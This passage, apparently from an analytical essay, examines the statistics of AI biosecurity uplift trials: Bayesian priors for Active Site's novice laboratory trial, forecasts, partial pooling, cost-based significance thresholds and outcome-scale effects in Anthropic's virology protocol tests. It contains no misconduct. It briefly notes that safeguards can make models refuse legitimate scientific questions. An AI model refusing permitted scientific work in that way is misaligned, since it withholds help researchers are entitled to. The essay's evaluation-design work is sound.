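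The p-value of 0.759 from Active Site's trial can't provide either number, because it is calculated on the assumption that there is no uplift. It also gives decision-makers little guidance on how much to change their minds. Righetti, writing for METR, observes that messy results are hard to reconcile with policymakers' demand for clear yes-or-no answers, and counts it as a benefit of the trial that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat. People can make small adjustments like these to a probability when the evidence is weak, but not to a yes-or-no verdict.

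Drug regulators have become more open to this approach. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of a draft guideline, covers the use of Bayesian methods for a trial's main analysis.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the study. The FDA's definition, quoted in Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Issues Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Methods for Clinical Trials* (2026), describes the prior as capturing the information that exists before the study. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown quantity. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the distribution after the study:

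posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

For a success rate, the most convenient prior is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It has an average of a/(a + b), and it behaves roughly like a record of a earlier successes and b earlier failures. If s of n participants then succeed, the analyst simply adds the new results to the old:

posterior = Beta(a + s, b + n − s)

In Active Site's trial, four of 77 people in the AI arm and five of 76 in the internet-only arm completed the core tasks. With a prior for each arm's success rate, one can draw a rate from each posterior, divide the AI arm's rate by the internet-only arm's, and repeat many times to get a distribution for the risk ratio. Comparing three priors shows how much this distribution depends on the choice of prior.

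- The flat prior is Beta(1, 1) in both arms, so every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. This looks neutral but isn't. Before any data, it gives a 25% chance that AI access at least doubles the success rate, and it makes 90% of novices succeeding as likely as 5%.
- The sceptical prior is Beta(9, 81) in both arms. It centres on a 10% success rate with no uplift, and leaves only about a 5% chance of a risk ratio above 2.15, the effect for which Hong and colleagues planned their trial.
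- The forecast-based prior uses the predictions that outsiders made before the results came in. Their median forecasts were 12% for the internet-only arm and 27% for the AI arm. Giving each forecast the weight of 25 participants, which is a judgment call, makes the priors Beta(3, 22) and Beta(6.75, 18.25).

| Prior | Risk ratio (posterior median) | 95% credible interval | Chance of any uplift | Chance of at least a doubling |
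|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.81 | 0.2 to 2.7 | 36% | 7% |
| Sceptical | 0.92 | 0.4 to 1.9 | 41% | 2% |
| Forecast-based | 1.34 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 75% | 19% |

With the flat prior, the credible interval almost matches the trial's confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, but the two have different interpretations. Given the prior and the model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies inside the credible interval. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

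The other two rows depend heavily on their priors. The sceptical prior is equivalent to data from 90 people per arm, more than the trial recruited, so it accounts for most of the narrowing of the interval. The forecast-based prior turns an estimate of slight harm into one of moderate help. The trial data moved that prior's median risk ratio a long way, from about 2.4 to 1.34. But the second and third rows lead to quite different conclusions about whether AI access might have tripled novices' success.

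### Forecasts of the trial as a source of priors

Parry and colleagues collected the forecasts by surveying 77 people before the results were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a track record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Group | Median forecast, internet-only arm | Median forecast, AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
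| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between groups are noisy, although the ranking held in more than 75% of their resampling checks.

The forecasters' main mistake was overestimating how much the chatbots would help. Their 12% forecast for the internet-only arm could easily have been about right, since a trial of this size would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time at that rate. But if the true rate in the AI arm had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 0.4%.

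With the forecast-based prior, the posterior average for the AI arm is 10.5%, twice the observed rate, because the formula adds 6.75 imaginary successes however wrong the forecast was. A prior with more weight on surprising outcomes would have yielded to the data faster. Using the superforecasters' medians at the same weight gives a risk ratio of 1.14 and an upper limit of 3.2, so picking better forecasters improves the estimate more than the upper limit.

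Forecasts can also connect uplift to risk. Parry and colleagues asked respondents for the probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 respondents who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical repeat of the study in which 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the internet-only arm succeeded, the median estimate was 0.7%.

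With enough answers of this kind, an analyst could weight each risk estimate by the posterior probability of the matching uplift and get a single expected risk. A significance test doesn't produce the probabilities needed for this calculation. The link between uplift and risk is the weak point, because nobody can check forecasts of rare catastrophes the way they can check forecasts of a trial's results.

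### Partial pooling across tasks

The analysis above uses only nine successes, although the trial recorded results on five tasks for all 153 people. One obvious way to use the rest is to analyse each task separately, but this leaves the harder tasks with very wide intervals. Another is to assume that AI access has the same effect on every task, which is probably false.

Partial pooling is a compromise. The model assumes that the true effects on the tasks differ, but that they all come from a common distribution, and it estimates the average and spread of that distribution from the data. It then pulls each task's estimate toward the average. In a simplified version, which works with logarithms of the risk ratios:

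pooled estimate for a task = w × (the task's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average across tasks)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across tasks, and s is the standard error of the task's own estimate. The smaller s is, the closer w is to one and the less the estimate moves.

Two tasks from the trial show the difference. In cell culture, 95 people succeeded and the risk ratio was 1.25. In RNA quantification, an additional task outside the core sequence, only 13 people succeeded and the ratio was 1.58. If τ is 0.2, the average ratio across the five tasks is about 1.15. Cell culture's own estimate gets 70% of the weight, so its ratio falls only to 1.22. RNA quantification's gets 13%, so its ratio falls to 1.20. RNA quantification no longer appears to have the larger effect, which seems right for a ratio based on eight successes against five.

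The five results from one participant are also related, because a careful person tends to do well at several tasks. Treating all 765 results as independent would make the intervals too narrow. A model with random effects for participants avoids this by giving each person a skill level, drawn from a bell curve whose spread the model estimates. When someone succeeds at every task, the estimate of their skill rises, and their results count for less as evidence about the chatbot.

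### Active Site's post-hoc estimates

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted four Bayesian models to the five tasks. Two estimated each task's effect independently and two used partial pooling. One model of each kind had random effects for participants.

The model comparison used leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores a model on how well it predicts each result from all the others. Adding random effects for participants' skill improved the score by about 54 points. Partial pooling across tasks added only about 2, a very small gain when each score has a standard error of about 16 (though some of that error cancels in a comparison). So the data strongly supported the random effects but barely favored partial pooling over treating tasks separately. This cross-validation also can't test predictions for a new task, because it never leaves out a whole task.

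The chosen model had both features. For the core sequence of three tasks, the estimated risk ratio was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% chance of some uplift. For a hypothetical new task of the same general type, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance of some uplift.

The first estimate is well above the observed ratio of 0.79, even though both describe the same three tasks. Only nine people completed all three, so the estimate relies mostly on results from the individual tasks, and the AI arm did better on four of the five. This is a sensible use of the data, but the positive sign comes from the model's assumptions about how the tasks relate, not from the number of people who finished all three.

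As a sensitivity check, Hong and colleagues compared the results of all four models. The pooled estimates were broadly similar, but the estimates for individual tasks differed. The comparison is reassuring about the structure of the model but provides little evidence about the priors. They call the priors "weakly informative" and do not give their values in the paper, although the analysis code is public.

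People have already misread these numbers. In its summary, Active Site called the range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the average novice a confidence interval. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, described the 1.4-fold figure as an improvement in step-by-step progress. The figure refers to success at a whole task, and a separate model in the trial paper covered progress through the steps.

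### Are effects above 2.6-fold ruled out?

Hong and colleagues wrote in their results that the upper bound of 2.62 "likely" ruled out larger effects on a typical task, but in their discussion they dropped "likely" and treated the bound as excluding those effects. Even if the model is correct, a 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance that the true ratio is above its upper end.

Two intervals in the paper have the same upper bound, 2.62, by coincidence, so the match doesn't make either bound more trustworthy. One is the confidence interval for completing all three core tasks, which is based on nine successes. The other is the credible interval for one new task, which is based on all five tasks and a model.

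The credible bound depends heavily on the prior, especially the prior for τ, the spread of effects across tasks, because five tasks contain very little information about that spread. The uncertainty about a new task includes both the uncertainty about the average effect and the spread around that average. In a rough calculation from the published ratios, the upper limit for a new task is about 1.9 if τ is 0.2 and about 3.6 if τ is 0.5. The observed ratios fit a τ of 0.2 better but can't exclude 0.5.

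The model also treats the tasks as exchangeable, which assumes there was no reason, before seeing the results, to expect AI access to help more with one task than another. But pipetting is mostly a manual skill, while molecular cloning includes planning done entirely on a computer, so there was reason to expect different effects. Virus production also depended on success at cell culture, so these two results are not separate draws from a population of tasks.

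In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to find out what went wrong in the cloning task. Of the 60 AI users who got as far as requesting materials, only 29 had a workable plan on their last attempt, and 12 succeeded. The original coding had implied that 56 of the 60 were on the right track. The chatbots' mistakes caused some of these failures, so the low ratio for cloning reflects a particular weakness of mid-2025 models. A distribution of effects that includes this task may be a poor guide to tasks where the models had no such weakness.

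A bound on the risk ratio for a "typical" task, meaning one of average difficulty, does not apply to the hardest tasks. The model estimates effects on the odds of success, and the same odds ratio gives different risk ratios for easy and hard tasks. An odds ratio of 1.6 raises a success rate from 78% to 85%, a risk ratio of 1.09, and raises a success rate from 7% to 11%, a risk ratio of about 1.5.

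Most importantly for misuse, a ratio for one task doesn't directly limit the ratio for a chain of tasks, because the gains multiply. If novices had a 20% chance at each of three independent tasks and AI access raised each chance 2.62-fold, the share completing all three would rise from 0.8% to about 14%, an 18-fold increase. For the three core tasks in this trial, the direct estimate (upper end 2.35) is better to quote, but it doesn't apply to a longer or different chain.

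The analysis supports only the narrower conclusion that access to mid-2025 models probably did not raise novices' success at an individual task like these by more than 2.6 times. This bound is useful, but policymakers shouldn't quote it as a general ceiling on uplift.

### Who chooses the prior and the model?

Critics of Bayesian estimates can object that, with only nine successes, an analyst can lower the upper limit from 3.4 to 1.9 just by switching between the three priors above. If a developer could declare a model acceptable whenever the chance of at least a doubling was below 5%, Active Site's result would pass with the sceptical prior and fail with the other two.

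The word "sceptical" is misleading here as well, because a prior that assigns uplift a low probability favours a developer hoping for a reassuring result, as the Bonferroni correction does. A cautious analyst would want to see at least one prior under which uplift is likely.

With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, all three priors would give an upper limit between 1.2 and 1.3, so the choice between them would matter little. But no one is likely to run a laboratory trial with 1,530 people, so the choice of prior will keep mattering for existing studies.

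A more practical reply is to publish the prior before the trial and later report the results under several alternative priors. According to Healthcare Economist's *How does FDA recommend using Bayesian Statistics to inform Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2026), the FDA's draft asks drug companies to specify their priors, success criteria and simulations in advance, and to disclose how they built the priors. Publishing the prior at least lets readers dispute it. Significance tests and non-inferiority tests also rest on judgments, such as the choice of margin.

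Simulation can show how often a prior would lead to errors. The analyst chooses a true effect, simulates thousands of trials, applies the planned rule to each one and counts the mistakes. For a trial of Active Site's size, suppose the base rate is 6.6% and AI access exactly doubles it. A rule that declares the model acceptable when the posterior probability of at least a doubling is below 5% would then wrongly accept the model about 6% of the time with the flat prior, about 1% with the forecast-based prior and over 20% with the sceptical prior. A regulator who saw those figures beforehand would probably reject the sceptical prior, or at least demand a stricter rule. Judging a method by its performance over repeated trials is not purely Bayesian, but it makes the method much harder to abuse.

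The second objection is that Hong and colleagues turned to pooling after unblinding, when they already knew that the primary outcome was uninformative and that the AI arm had done better on most tasks. They labelled the analysis post hoc. The four models roughly agreed, and cross-validation limited the freedom to choose among them because it selects for predictive accuracy, not effect size. But cross-validation didn't constrain earlier choices, such as pooling at all or counting the pipetting warm-up as one of the five tasks. The estimates of 1.32 and 1.42 are best treated as a good first guess that another trial should test.

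For that next trial, researchers could register the hierarchical model, its priors and the list of tasks before anyone starts work. Forecasts could supply one of the priors. After learning the 2025 results, the respondents surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median forecast of 7% for the AI arm in a 2026 repeat, and the middle half of the forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. These forecasts may be too low, because the respondents had expected too much from the 2025 models and now seem to have overcorrected. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back in the cloning task. A prior that narrow would also take a lot of data to overturn.

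## The case for error rates set by the cost of each mistake

Even with a posterior probability of dangerous uplift, a developer has to decide how high that probability must be to justify delaying a release or adding safeguards. The right threshold depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. The developer could restrict a model that gives no important uplift (a false alarm) or release one that does (a miss). Supporters of loss-based error rates would set each study's significance level by weighing how bad these two mistakes would be, instead of using 5% every time.

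The usual 5% false-alarm rate and 20% miss rate are only conventions. Cohen (1992) explained in *A Power Primer* that power well below 80% would risk too many misses, while power well above it would probably require more participants than researchers had the resources for. The conventional miss rate is four times the false-alarm rate, which suits research where a false alarm is the worse mistake, for example because other scientists may spend years building on it.

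Misuse testing may reverse the usual priority of avoiding false positives over false negatives. OpenAI wanted its 2024 trial to be a "tripwire" that would signal a need for caution and further testing, and wrote in its report that false negatives could do much more harm than false positives when evaluating a model's risk.

Vaccaro and colleagues agree, and want uplift studies to "invert the usual priorities of behavioral science". They recommend at least 95% power at the 5% level, but 95% power only makes the false-negative rate equal to the false-positive rate, not lower. For an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, a one-sided test would also need 87 participants per arm, compared with 50 at 80% power.

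### What a looser test buys

When researchers can't recruit more people, they can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms. With 25 people per arm, the standard error of the difference between arms is 0.283 standard deviations, so a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations is 1.77 standard errors above zero. A one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate has a threshold of 1.645 standard errors, and the observed difference exceeds it 55% of the time. Raising the false alarm rate to 20% lowers the threshold to 0.84 standard errors, which the observed difference exceeds 82% of the time.

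| One-sided significance level | Power to detect an effect of 0.5 | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 45% |
| 10% | 69% | 31% |
| 20% | 82% | 18% |
| 45% | 95% | 5% |

Raising the significance level from 5% to 20% increases the false positive rate by 15 percentage points and reduces the false negative rate by 27 points. To get the same power at the 5% level, the researchers would need about twice as many participants. The last row is equivalent to a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.5.

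Jerzy Neyman wrote in 1957 that the significance level should depend on the circumstances of each problem (quoted in Lakens 2019). Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, propose choosing the level that minimizes the average of the false-positive and miss rates at the smallest effect that matters. With 25 people per arm and an effect of 0.5, that level is 19%, and the miss rate is also 19%. To justify a level of around 20%, it is therefore enough to treat both mistakes as equally bad and uplift as at least as likely as no uplift.

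### A rule for when to act

If the costs differ, or one hypothesis is more likely than the other, the threshold should change. Let p be the probability before the study that an effect of the stated size exists. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed data if the effect exists, divided by the probability of the same data if there is no effect. Multiplying the prior odds, p/(1 − p), by this ratio gives the odds of an effect after the study.

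The expected loss from acting is the cost of a false alarm times the probability, given the data, that there is no effect. The expected loss from not acting is the cost of a miss times the probability that there is one. A developer who wants to minimize expected loss should act when the second figure is larger, which works out as:

act if likelihood ratio > [cost of a false alarm × (1 − p)] / [cost of a miss × p]

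Suppose there is a 20% chance that the chatbot in the invented study adds 10 points and an 80% chance that it adds nothing. A false alarm would cost $100 million in delayed benefits, and a miss would cost $1 billion in expected harm. The developer should then act if the likelihood ratio for a 10-point effect versus no effect exceeds (100 × 0.8) / (1,000 × 0.2), or 0.4. If the observed gap is normally distributed, the ratio reaches 0.4 at a gap of about 2 points.

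The observed gap was 10 points, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.8, so the developer should act. The two-sided test gave a p-value of 0.08, which would have led the developer not to act.

The table compares the expected loss under this rule with the loss under other policies.

| Policy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0% | 100% | $200 million |
| Act if significant at 5% | 5% | 45% | $94 million |
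| Always act | 100% | 0% | $80 million |
| Act if significant at 20% | 20% | 18% | $51 million |
| Act if likelihood ratio exceeds 0.4 | 36% | 8% | $45 million |

With these costs, a developer who used the conventional 5% test would do worse than one who restricted the model without running a study. The 20% test gets most of the available benefit, even though 20% isn't the best level. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, the same calculation would give a best level of about 5%, so the convention is reasonable when uplift is fairly unlikely and both mistakes are equally bad.

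The example is simpler than any real decision, in which the chatbot might add 3 points or 25. A fuller analysis would average the loss over every possible effect.

### The precedent in drug regulation

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) did this calculation for drug trials using real data on disease. They calculated that the significance threshold that minimizes expected harm is between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. The FDA's usual threshold is a one-sided 2.5%, whether a drug treats a mild condition or a fatal one.

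An earlier working paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), measured costs in health rather than money. It set the cost of rejecting an effective drug equal to the severity of the disease, a combined measure of deaths and years lived with disability per person affected. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. It set the cost of approving an ineffective drug at 0.07, the score on the same measure for the side effects of medical treatment in general. It also counted harm to patients during the trial and harm from delaying an effective drug, then chose the sample size and threshold that together minimized expected harm.

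For pancreatic cancer, a miss is therefore about ten times as bad as a false approval, and the best threshold was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, a miss is slightly less bad than a false approval, and the best threshold was 1.2%.

Montazerhodjat and Lo's work is a good precedent for setting the threshold by the cost of each mistake, but it only partly applies to misuse testing. They could estimate the severity of a disease from national health statistics, and no comparable data exist for catastrophes that have never happened. Their optimal trial for pancreatic cancer also had a large sample of 1,027 patients per arm, so it would miss an effective drug only about 1% of the time, even with the small effect they assumed.

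In a small study, the prior and a high cost for misses can affect the decision much more than the data do. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that the threshold for approving a drug can become negative, so that a regulator would approve it even if its patients did slightly worse than the control group. In an uplift study with 25 people per arm, an effect of 0.5 and an even chance of uplift, the threshold becomes negative once a miss costs more than 4.8 times as much as a false alarm. A developer would then restrict the model even if both arms had the same average.

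### The case against loose thresholds

False alarms lead developers to withhold useful tools. In the post for METR, Righetti says safeguards can make models refuse scientific questions, and expects this to matter more as AI becomes more useful to scientists. Some of those scientists will be working on vaccines and treatments, so a false alarm may lead to deaths too.

Frequent false alarms may also lead people to ignore real ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily. Suppose one model in ten provides an uplift of 0.5 standard deviations and the rest provide none. With 25 people per arm, about 69% of the alarms from a test at the 20% significance level would be false, compared with 45% at the 5% level. A developer that tested ten harmless models at the 20% level would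 have an 89% chance of at least one false alarm.

Another problem is that nobody knows the cost of a catastrophe well enough to set a threshold. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is one of the few attempts to estimate it. In its scenario, AI increases the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work for a biological attack by 10 percentage points, and also helps with planning. Without further safeguards, expected deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the increase at about $100 billion a year. But the 90% range for deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, and the experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave a similarly wide range of estimates.

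That uncertainty changes the threshold a lot. Suppose a study with 25 people per arm has to distinguish no effect from an effect of 0.5, and the larger effect would mean that Righetti's scenario had come true. Assume there is a 1% chance of this, a false alarm costs $1 billion, and a miss goes uncorrected for a year. If the miss costs $100 billion, the best significance level is 19%. That level falls to 1.5% if the cost is ten times lower and rises to 66% if it is ten times higher. Righetti's range is wide enough to make either figure defensible.

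A flexible threshold is also open to abuse. If researchers choose it after seeing a p-value of 0.12, a worried critic can argue for 20% and a developer for 10%, each with plausible costs. Both can adjust the two costs, the prior and the effect size, and supporters of strict tests want to remove that freedom.

### Can a second test keep false alarms down?

Much of the case against loose thresholds depends on the assumption that a single alarm would block a release. A developer could instead use a loose test to decide whether to run a larger and stricter one, which is close to what OpenAI meant by a tripwire.

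For example, the first trial might have 25 people per arm and a 20% significance level. If the result is significant, the developer adds temporary safeguards and runs a new trial with 100 people per arm at the 5% level. Both trials would give a significant result 1% of the time (0.20 × 0.05) if the chatbot had no effect, and about 80% of the time (0.82 × 0.97) if its true effect were 0.5.

The two-step plan uses an average of 90 participants if there is no uplift and about 215 if there is. A single trial with the same error rates would always need about 160. The second trial may take months, and it can't catch the 18% of dangerous models that pass the first test. One harmless model in five would also receive temporary safeguards it doesn't need.

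The response to a result can also depend on which significance level it passes. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* considers testing at several levels instead of seeking a single best one, using a trial of diets for overweight dogs as its example. In an uplift study, a result significant only at the 20% level might lead to closer monitoring, and one significant at the 1% level might delay the release. People would be less likely to ignore a weak alarm if they had been told in advance that it called for only a small response.

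Uncertainty about the costs is a harder objection to answer. A fixed 5% level also implies a view about costs, even if nobody states it. With 25 people per arm, an effect of 0.5 and an even chance of uplift, a one-sided 5% test minimizes expected loss only if a false alarm is nearly four times as bad as a miss. Few people would defend that ratio for a catastrophic risk. So 5% is probably wrong, but that doesn't establish whether 20% or 60% is right. Rough cost estimates seem good enough to justify a moderately loose first test, but not to calculate a precise threshold.

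Registering the level and the costs behind it before the trial would prevent most of the abuse. Who sets them also matters, because false alarms mostly hurt the developer, while a miss would mostly hurt the public. Montazerhodjat and Lo faced a similar conflict between patients and drug companies. They proposed that an advisory board of patients, physicians, companies and regulators estimate the costs, and that the FDA make the final decision so that no group could manipulate the process. Governments could set up something similar for AI misuse.

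### Safeguards built in advance and releases that can be reversed

A developer can also change the cost of each mistake. Righetti, writing for METR, argues that AI companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Filters that block dangerous biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waits for a worrying result may have to delay its release or deploy untested safeguards. Using safeguards early lets the company improve them through stress tests and customer feedback, so they should block fewer legitimate questions.

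Better safeguards reduce the cost of a false alarm, which justifies a looser test but also makes the test less valuable. In the earlier example, running the study and following the loss-minimizing rule saves about $35 million compared with always restricting the model. If early work on safeguards cut the cost of a false alarm from $100 million to $20 million, the saving would fall to under $3 million. A developer might then reasonably keep the safeguards on and focus on checking that they work.

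Righetti also argues that developers can tolerate some error when a release is reversible. A company that keeps control of a model can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds dangerous uplift. A few months of higher risk may be acceptable if misuse is unlikely. Righetti therefore proposes large trials perhaps twice a year, with cheaper benchmark tests for each model released in between.

The table shows how much this could matter under the loss rule, using the same assumptions as the $100 billion example except for how long a miss lasts.

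| Time before a miss is corrected | Cost of a miss | Best significance level | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $50 billion | 10% | 31% |
| 1 year | $100 billion | 19% | 19% |
| 5 years | $500 billion | 51% | 4% |

Reversibility therefore weakens the case for very loose tests, at least for models that a company runs on its own servers. A developer can't withdraw a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) after publishing them, so the five-year row is more relevant to those models. Righetti accepts that the argument fails for such releases, or when the stakes are intolerably high or the next trial is too far away. Even with a model that a company controls, adding safeguards later can't undo what a would-be attacker has already learned from it.

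## Do outcome scales hide the effect?

All four approaches depend on how researchers score the participants. Active Site's primary outcome recorded only whether a novice completed three tasks, and nine of 153 did. A floor effect occurs when nearly everyone fails and the scores can't show who came close. A ceiling effect occurs when nearly everyone succeeds, which leaves the AI system little room to help.

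### One uplift, five pass marks

Suppose people with only the internet average 40 points on a hard task, with a standard deviation of 20, and a chatbot adds 10 points to everyone's score. With 75 people per arm, researchers who compare average scores using a one-sided test at the 5% level have 92% power. The table shows the power if they instead record only whether each person passed and use Fisher's exact test.

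| Pass mark | Expected passes, internet-only arm | Expected passes, AI arm | Risk ratio | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72 | 74 | 1.03 | 9% |
| 25 | 58 | 67 | 1.16 | 55% |
| 45 | 30 | 45 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 65 | 8 | 17 | 2.1 | 55% |
| 85 | 1 | 3 | 3.3 | 9% |

The chatbot adds the same 10 points in every row, but the researchers would almost certainly miss the effect with a pass mark of 85 or 5. They can expect only about four passes in the whole trial at 85, and only about four failures at 5.

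The risk ratio also changes, from 1.03 to 3.3. A developer with a limit of 2× would accept this chatbot with a pass mark of 45 but reject it with a pass mark of 65. A margin stated as a risk ratio therefore means little unless the difficulty of the task is also fixed.

The base rate of 6.6% in the trial by Hong and colleagues corresponds to a pass mark of about 70 on this scale. An uplift of half a standard deviation would have raised success to about 16%, and the trial would have had roughly a 45% chance of detecting it. Active Site says differences could be easier to detect in its single-task results because their success rates were closer to 50%. The success rate was closer to 50% in cell culture, but fewer than one person in five succeeded in the other two core tasks and RNA quantification.

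### What a pass mark throws away

Even the best pass mark in the table gives less power than the full scores. If the pass mark is at the median, a small uplift of δ standard deviations moves about 0.40 × δ of the participants from failing to passing, because 0.40 is the height of a standard bell curve at its centre. A yes-or-no result with a 50% pass rate has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standardized effect shrinks from δ to 0.80 × δ. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, and 0.80² is 0.64, so 100 people scored this way provide as much information as 64 people with full scores.

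For any pass mark, the formula is:

share of the effective sample kept = h² / [p(1 − p)]

Here p is the pass rate and h is the height of the bell curve at the pass mark.

| What researchers record | Share of the effective sample kept |
|---|---|
| Full score | 100% |
| Five ordered grades, equally common | 90% |
| Three ordered grades, equally common | 79% |
| Pass or fail, 50% pass | 64% |
| Pass or fail, 20% pass | 49% |
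| Pass or fail, 5% pass | 22% |

Splitting scores at the median reduces statistical power as much as discarding about a third of the sample, and a very hard pass/fail test is equivalent to discarding more than three quarters. Using five grades recovers most of that loss without requiring graders to distinguish a 61 from a 63, which few can do reliably.

These figures assume that the full score measures the skill that matters and that the AI system helps everyone equally. A pass mark has the advantage of being easy to interpret. If passing means producing a working sample, readers know what a participant achieved, whereas a six-point gain on a rubric might only reflect tidier formatting.

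### When nearly everyone succeeds

Anthropic's eight-person laboratory pilot is a clear case of a ceiling effect, because even the internet-only participants did well. If each arm had four people, Fisher's test could have reached significance only if everyone in one arm succeeded and everyone in the other failed. With internet-only participants succeeding, even a perfect result among the AI users would not have shown a significant uplift.

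Anthropic concluded from the high scores that tacit knowledge (skills that are hard to put into words) may be a smaller barrier than many people have suggested. This claim is about the base rate, so it doesn't require a comparison between arms, but eight people doing basic tasks are weak evidence for it. The later trial gave it mixed support. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet-only arm succeeded at it. However, most participants failed at cloning and virus production.

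### Time and number of attempts

Time to completion can distinguish between people who all eventually pass. In the pipetting warm-up, 82% of the AI arm and 78% of the internet-only arm succeeded (p = 0.33), so the pass rates show little difference between the arms. But half of the AI arm had succeeded after about two days, compared with three days for the internet-only arm. A log-rank test, which compares how quickly people in each arm succeed over the whole trial, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.016.

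A different analysis of the same times gave a much weaker result. Hong and colleagues compared the average time each arm spent without success over 53 days, and the AI arm's average was about three days shorter (p = 0.36). People who never succeeded count for the full 53 days in that average, which adds a lot of noise.

Cell culture is the best evidence of uplift on a single task. Comparing only the success rates (68.8% against 55.3%) with Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.059. But half of the AI arm had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet-only arm, and the log-rank test, which takes this timing into account, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.012. Some of that decrease comes from no longer using Fisher's test, which is conservative. The z-test in the original registration would have given about 0.04 for the same success rates, so whether they differ significantly at the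 5% level depends on the test.

Speed is still a slightly unreliable measure here because participants worked on several tasks in parallel. Someone who put cell culture aside to try cloning would look slow at cell culture. Hong and colleagues therefore treat time as a rough guide to overall efficiency.

The number of attempts needed to succeed has a worse problem, because it is defined only for participants who succeeded. If a chatbot helps weaker participants succeed on their tenth try, the AI arm's average number of attempts goes up.

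Neither measure helps much when hardly anyone finishes. On the primary outcome, the arms' average times differed by about a tenth of a day. Recording progress along the way can help. Scale AI did this every 30 minutes in its study of computer-based tasks lasting up to 13 hours.

### Counting critical failures

Anthropic's virology protocol trials show that a finer scale can detect uplift that a pass-or-fail outcome would miss. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a protocol. Graders scored the protocols against a 96-point rubric that includes 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. In the April 2026 comparison, nobody wrote a complete protocol, so a pass-or-fail outcome would have been zero in every arm. Yet Anthropic reports that the 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six with only the internet.

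| AI system used | Average rubric score | Average critical failures (of 18) | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.61 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | — | 4.3 | 3 |

Comparisons between models are much less reliable than the comparison with the internet-only group. People using Claude Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than people using the older Claude Opus 4.5, but they had one day less, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may explain some of the difference. With ten people per group and a plausible standard deviation of two failures, chance could easily produce a gap of one.

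The two scales also show different amounts of change. Claude Opus 4 and 4.6 have almost the same rubric score, but their failure counts differ by 1.8. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the internet-only group's average score as 0.27, so rubric scores have plenty of room to rise or fall, but it is hard to know how much a given difference in score matters.

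An automated test of Claude Mythos 5 shows how a rubric can mislead. The model scored 0.77 on a long virology task, below Claude Mythos Preview's 0.81 and Anthropic's 0.80 benchmark for notable capability. According to Anthropic, the newer model wrote shorter answers and often skipped small sub-steps that earn points, so the lower score did not reflect a loss of ability. Length could also distort scores in a human trial if one arm's plans are longer because a chatbot wrote parts of them.

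Failure counts are more closely connected to success, since a protocol with no critical failures should work on paper. If all 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 6.6 failures per protocol would mean that about one protocol in 3,700 had none. An average of 4.3 would mean about one in 140. That would be a 27-fold uplift in protocols with no critical failures, but a trial of 12 people would have almost no chance of detecting it.

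But the failures are probably not independent or equally likely. If nearly everyone fails at the same two or three points, removing the other failures barely changes the chance of a complete protocol. Publishing how often people failed at each point would help settle this, though it might also reveal the hard parts to an attacker. Even someone with a perfect score would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic says is difficult for experts too.

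### Steps and the proportional-odds model

The AI arm's lead at 21 of 22 laboratory steps doesn't show how large the effect was. To estimate that from each person's furthest step, Hong and colleagues fitted a proportional-odds model to each of the four tasks:

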